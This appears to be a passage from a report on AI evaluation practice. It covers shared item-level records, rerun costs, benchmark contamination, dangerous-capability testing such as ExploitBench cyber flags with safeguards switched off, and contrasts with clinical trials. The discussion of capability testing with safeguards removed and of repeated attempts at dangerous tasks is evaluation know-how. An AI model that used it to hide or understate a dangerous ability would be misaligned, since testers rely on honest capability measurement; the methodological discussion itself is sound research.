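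Testing every model under identical conditions can also be unfair. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond for an answer in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% under this rule, well below the 25% expected from guessing. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt recommended by Z.ai, its Chinese developer.

Rerunning simple tests is fairly cheap, at about $1 per result in Batzner and colleagues' middle estimate of $221,000 for repeating their whole collection. Harbor's large run of agent tasks, by contrast, cost more than $300,000 for only eight models. A government could easily afford either sum, but most university researchers could not.

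Agent tests could raise the $221,000 estimate substantially. The collection includes six runs of CocoaBench, an agent test, that cost an average of $217 each. If 1% of the 230,000 results came from tests this expensive, repeating those results alone would cost about $500,000.

Evaluators can save money by asking fewer questions. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) describes adaptive testing, which chooses questions to match the model's ability, since a strong model's answers to easy questions reveal little about its ability. But somebody first has to estimate each question's difficulty from many models' answers. Shared item-level records would make that easier, so central testing and shared records can support each other.

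Researchers can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn, whatever their budget, unless someone kept a copy. Epoch AI has no results of its own for PaLM and Gopher because Google and DeepMind used them only internally. Claude Mythos Preview was also unavailable to the public at first, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos*. CAISI tested a version with some safeguards switched off, but independent researchers can't count on that kind of access. The developer's records may be the only evidence about a model they can't run.

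### Which comparisons need item-level records?

The case for shared item-level records is strongest when an average could hide something important. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of MMLU-Pro, on which newer models score much higher. The models may have improved, or their developers may have trained them on the questions. Averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but item-level results might, for instance by showing that a model does much better on old, widely copied questions than on new ones of similar difficulty.

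But many useful comparisons need much less:

| Purpose | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|
| Rank models roughly, or follow progress over several years | Overall scores on overlapping tests |
| Decide which of two similar models is better at a task | Results on the same items under the same conditions |
| Find faulty or leaked questions | The items and many models' answers |
| Show that a model has a dangerous ability | A reliable record of the model succeeding |
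| Argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability | Full logs, many attempts and evidence that the testers tried hard |

ECI is good enough for the first purpose, and Epoch AI built it without shared item-level records. For the second purpose, percentages alone may not be enough, for the reason shown by the paired comparison of two GPQA Diamond runs. An evaluator who runs both models has all the necessary records, so a shared format matters only if the runs come from different evaluators.

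Dangerous abilities are harder to judge from an average. ExploitBench, which CAISI used to test GLM-5.2, gives a model 41 software flaws and awards up to 16 "flags" for each, from causing a crash to taking full control of the program. The score is the share of available flags that the model captures. Suppose all 16 are available for every flaw. A model that captures only the three easiest flags for each flaw scores 19% (123 of 656) but can't build a complete attack. A model that captures all 16 for eight flaws and none for the rest scores 20% (128 of 656) and can build complete attacks on those eight.

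An overall capability score is an even poorer guide. CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tests and found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, though its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Someone who relied on the overall scale would have underestimated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities by about two months of progress.

Statistics can still help show that a danger has increased. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building attacks. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 1% of attempts, testers who try 50 times have a 61% chance of seeing no success. A criminal who tries 500 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

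Logs help testers tell whether a model failed, refused or ran out of time. Testers can't learn from a refusal what a model could do without its safeguards, so CAISI switched off some safeguards on the US models in its capability tests. Testers still need to try better tools and more attempts to find out what a model can do.

### How models differ from patients

The clinical trials in this comparison studied people, and AI models differ from people in ways that make standards more important for some purposes and less important for others.

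An evaluator can run the same model on a test again, and the first run will not affect the second as long as nobody has retrained the model or saved its notes. The painkiller researchers could not go back and ask their patients how they had felt an hour after a dose. Missing information is therefore less of a problem in AI evaluation while the model is still available. Evaluators can also create the overlap that linking requires by running a few models on both tests. The ability to rerun models is the strongest reason to think that AI evaluation can manage with looser standards than medicine.

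Evaluators could borrow the idea of a placebo group by all running the same older model alongside each new one. Readers could then compare how far each new model was ahead of the older one. Some differences in method would cancel out, but not all, because a scaffold can help one model much more than another, as Bjarnason and colleagues found.

AI results go out of date faster than medical ones. A statin trial from the 1990s is still informative because human bodies have hardly changed since then, but few people choosing a model today need to know how LLaMA 65B performed in 2023. Evaluators therefore have less reason to spend years converting old results, but also less time to record how a model behaves before its developer replaces it. This favours a simple standard that they can adopt quickly and add to later.

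Evaluators also have far more control over a model than doctors have over a patient. They can hold the prompt, tools and time limit constant, which makes a fair comparison easier. But they can try 20 prompts in an afternoon and publish only the best result. A drug company would find it much harder to run 20 trials and hide 19 of them. The ease of testing strengthens the case for recording every run, and for choosing the tests in advance as CAISI did.

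A large medical trial tends to have thousands of patients and a limited number of questions for each, while an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. Many of those models come from the same few companies, and one may be a slightly altered copy of another, so they are not a random sample. Pooling more logs can improve the estimates for particular models and questions. It does less to support general claims about AI models, because a hundred extra tests of the same 35 models add no new models to the sample.

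A model has no medical privacy to protect, so evaluators can publish its answers more freely than doctors can publish patients' records. But developers could train later models on the published questions, which might make the benchmark invalid, whereas a statin trial remains valid after its records become public. Epoch AI shows its GPQA Diamond logs only to visitors who pass a check designed to keep out automated programs. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows the models' work on only ten public questions.
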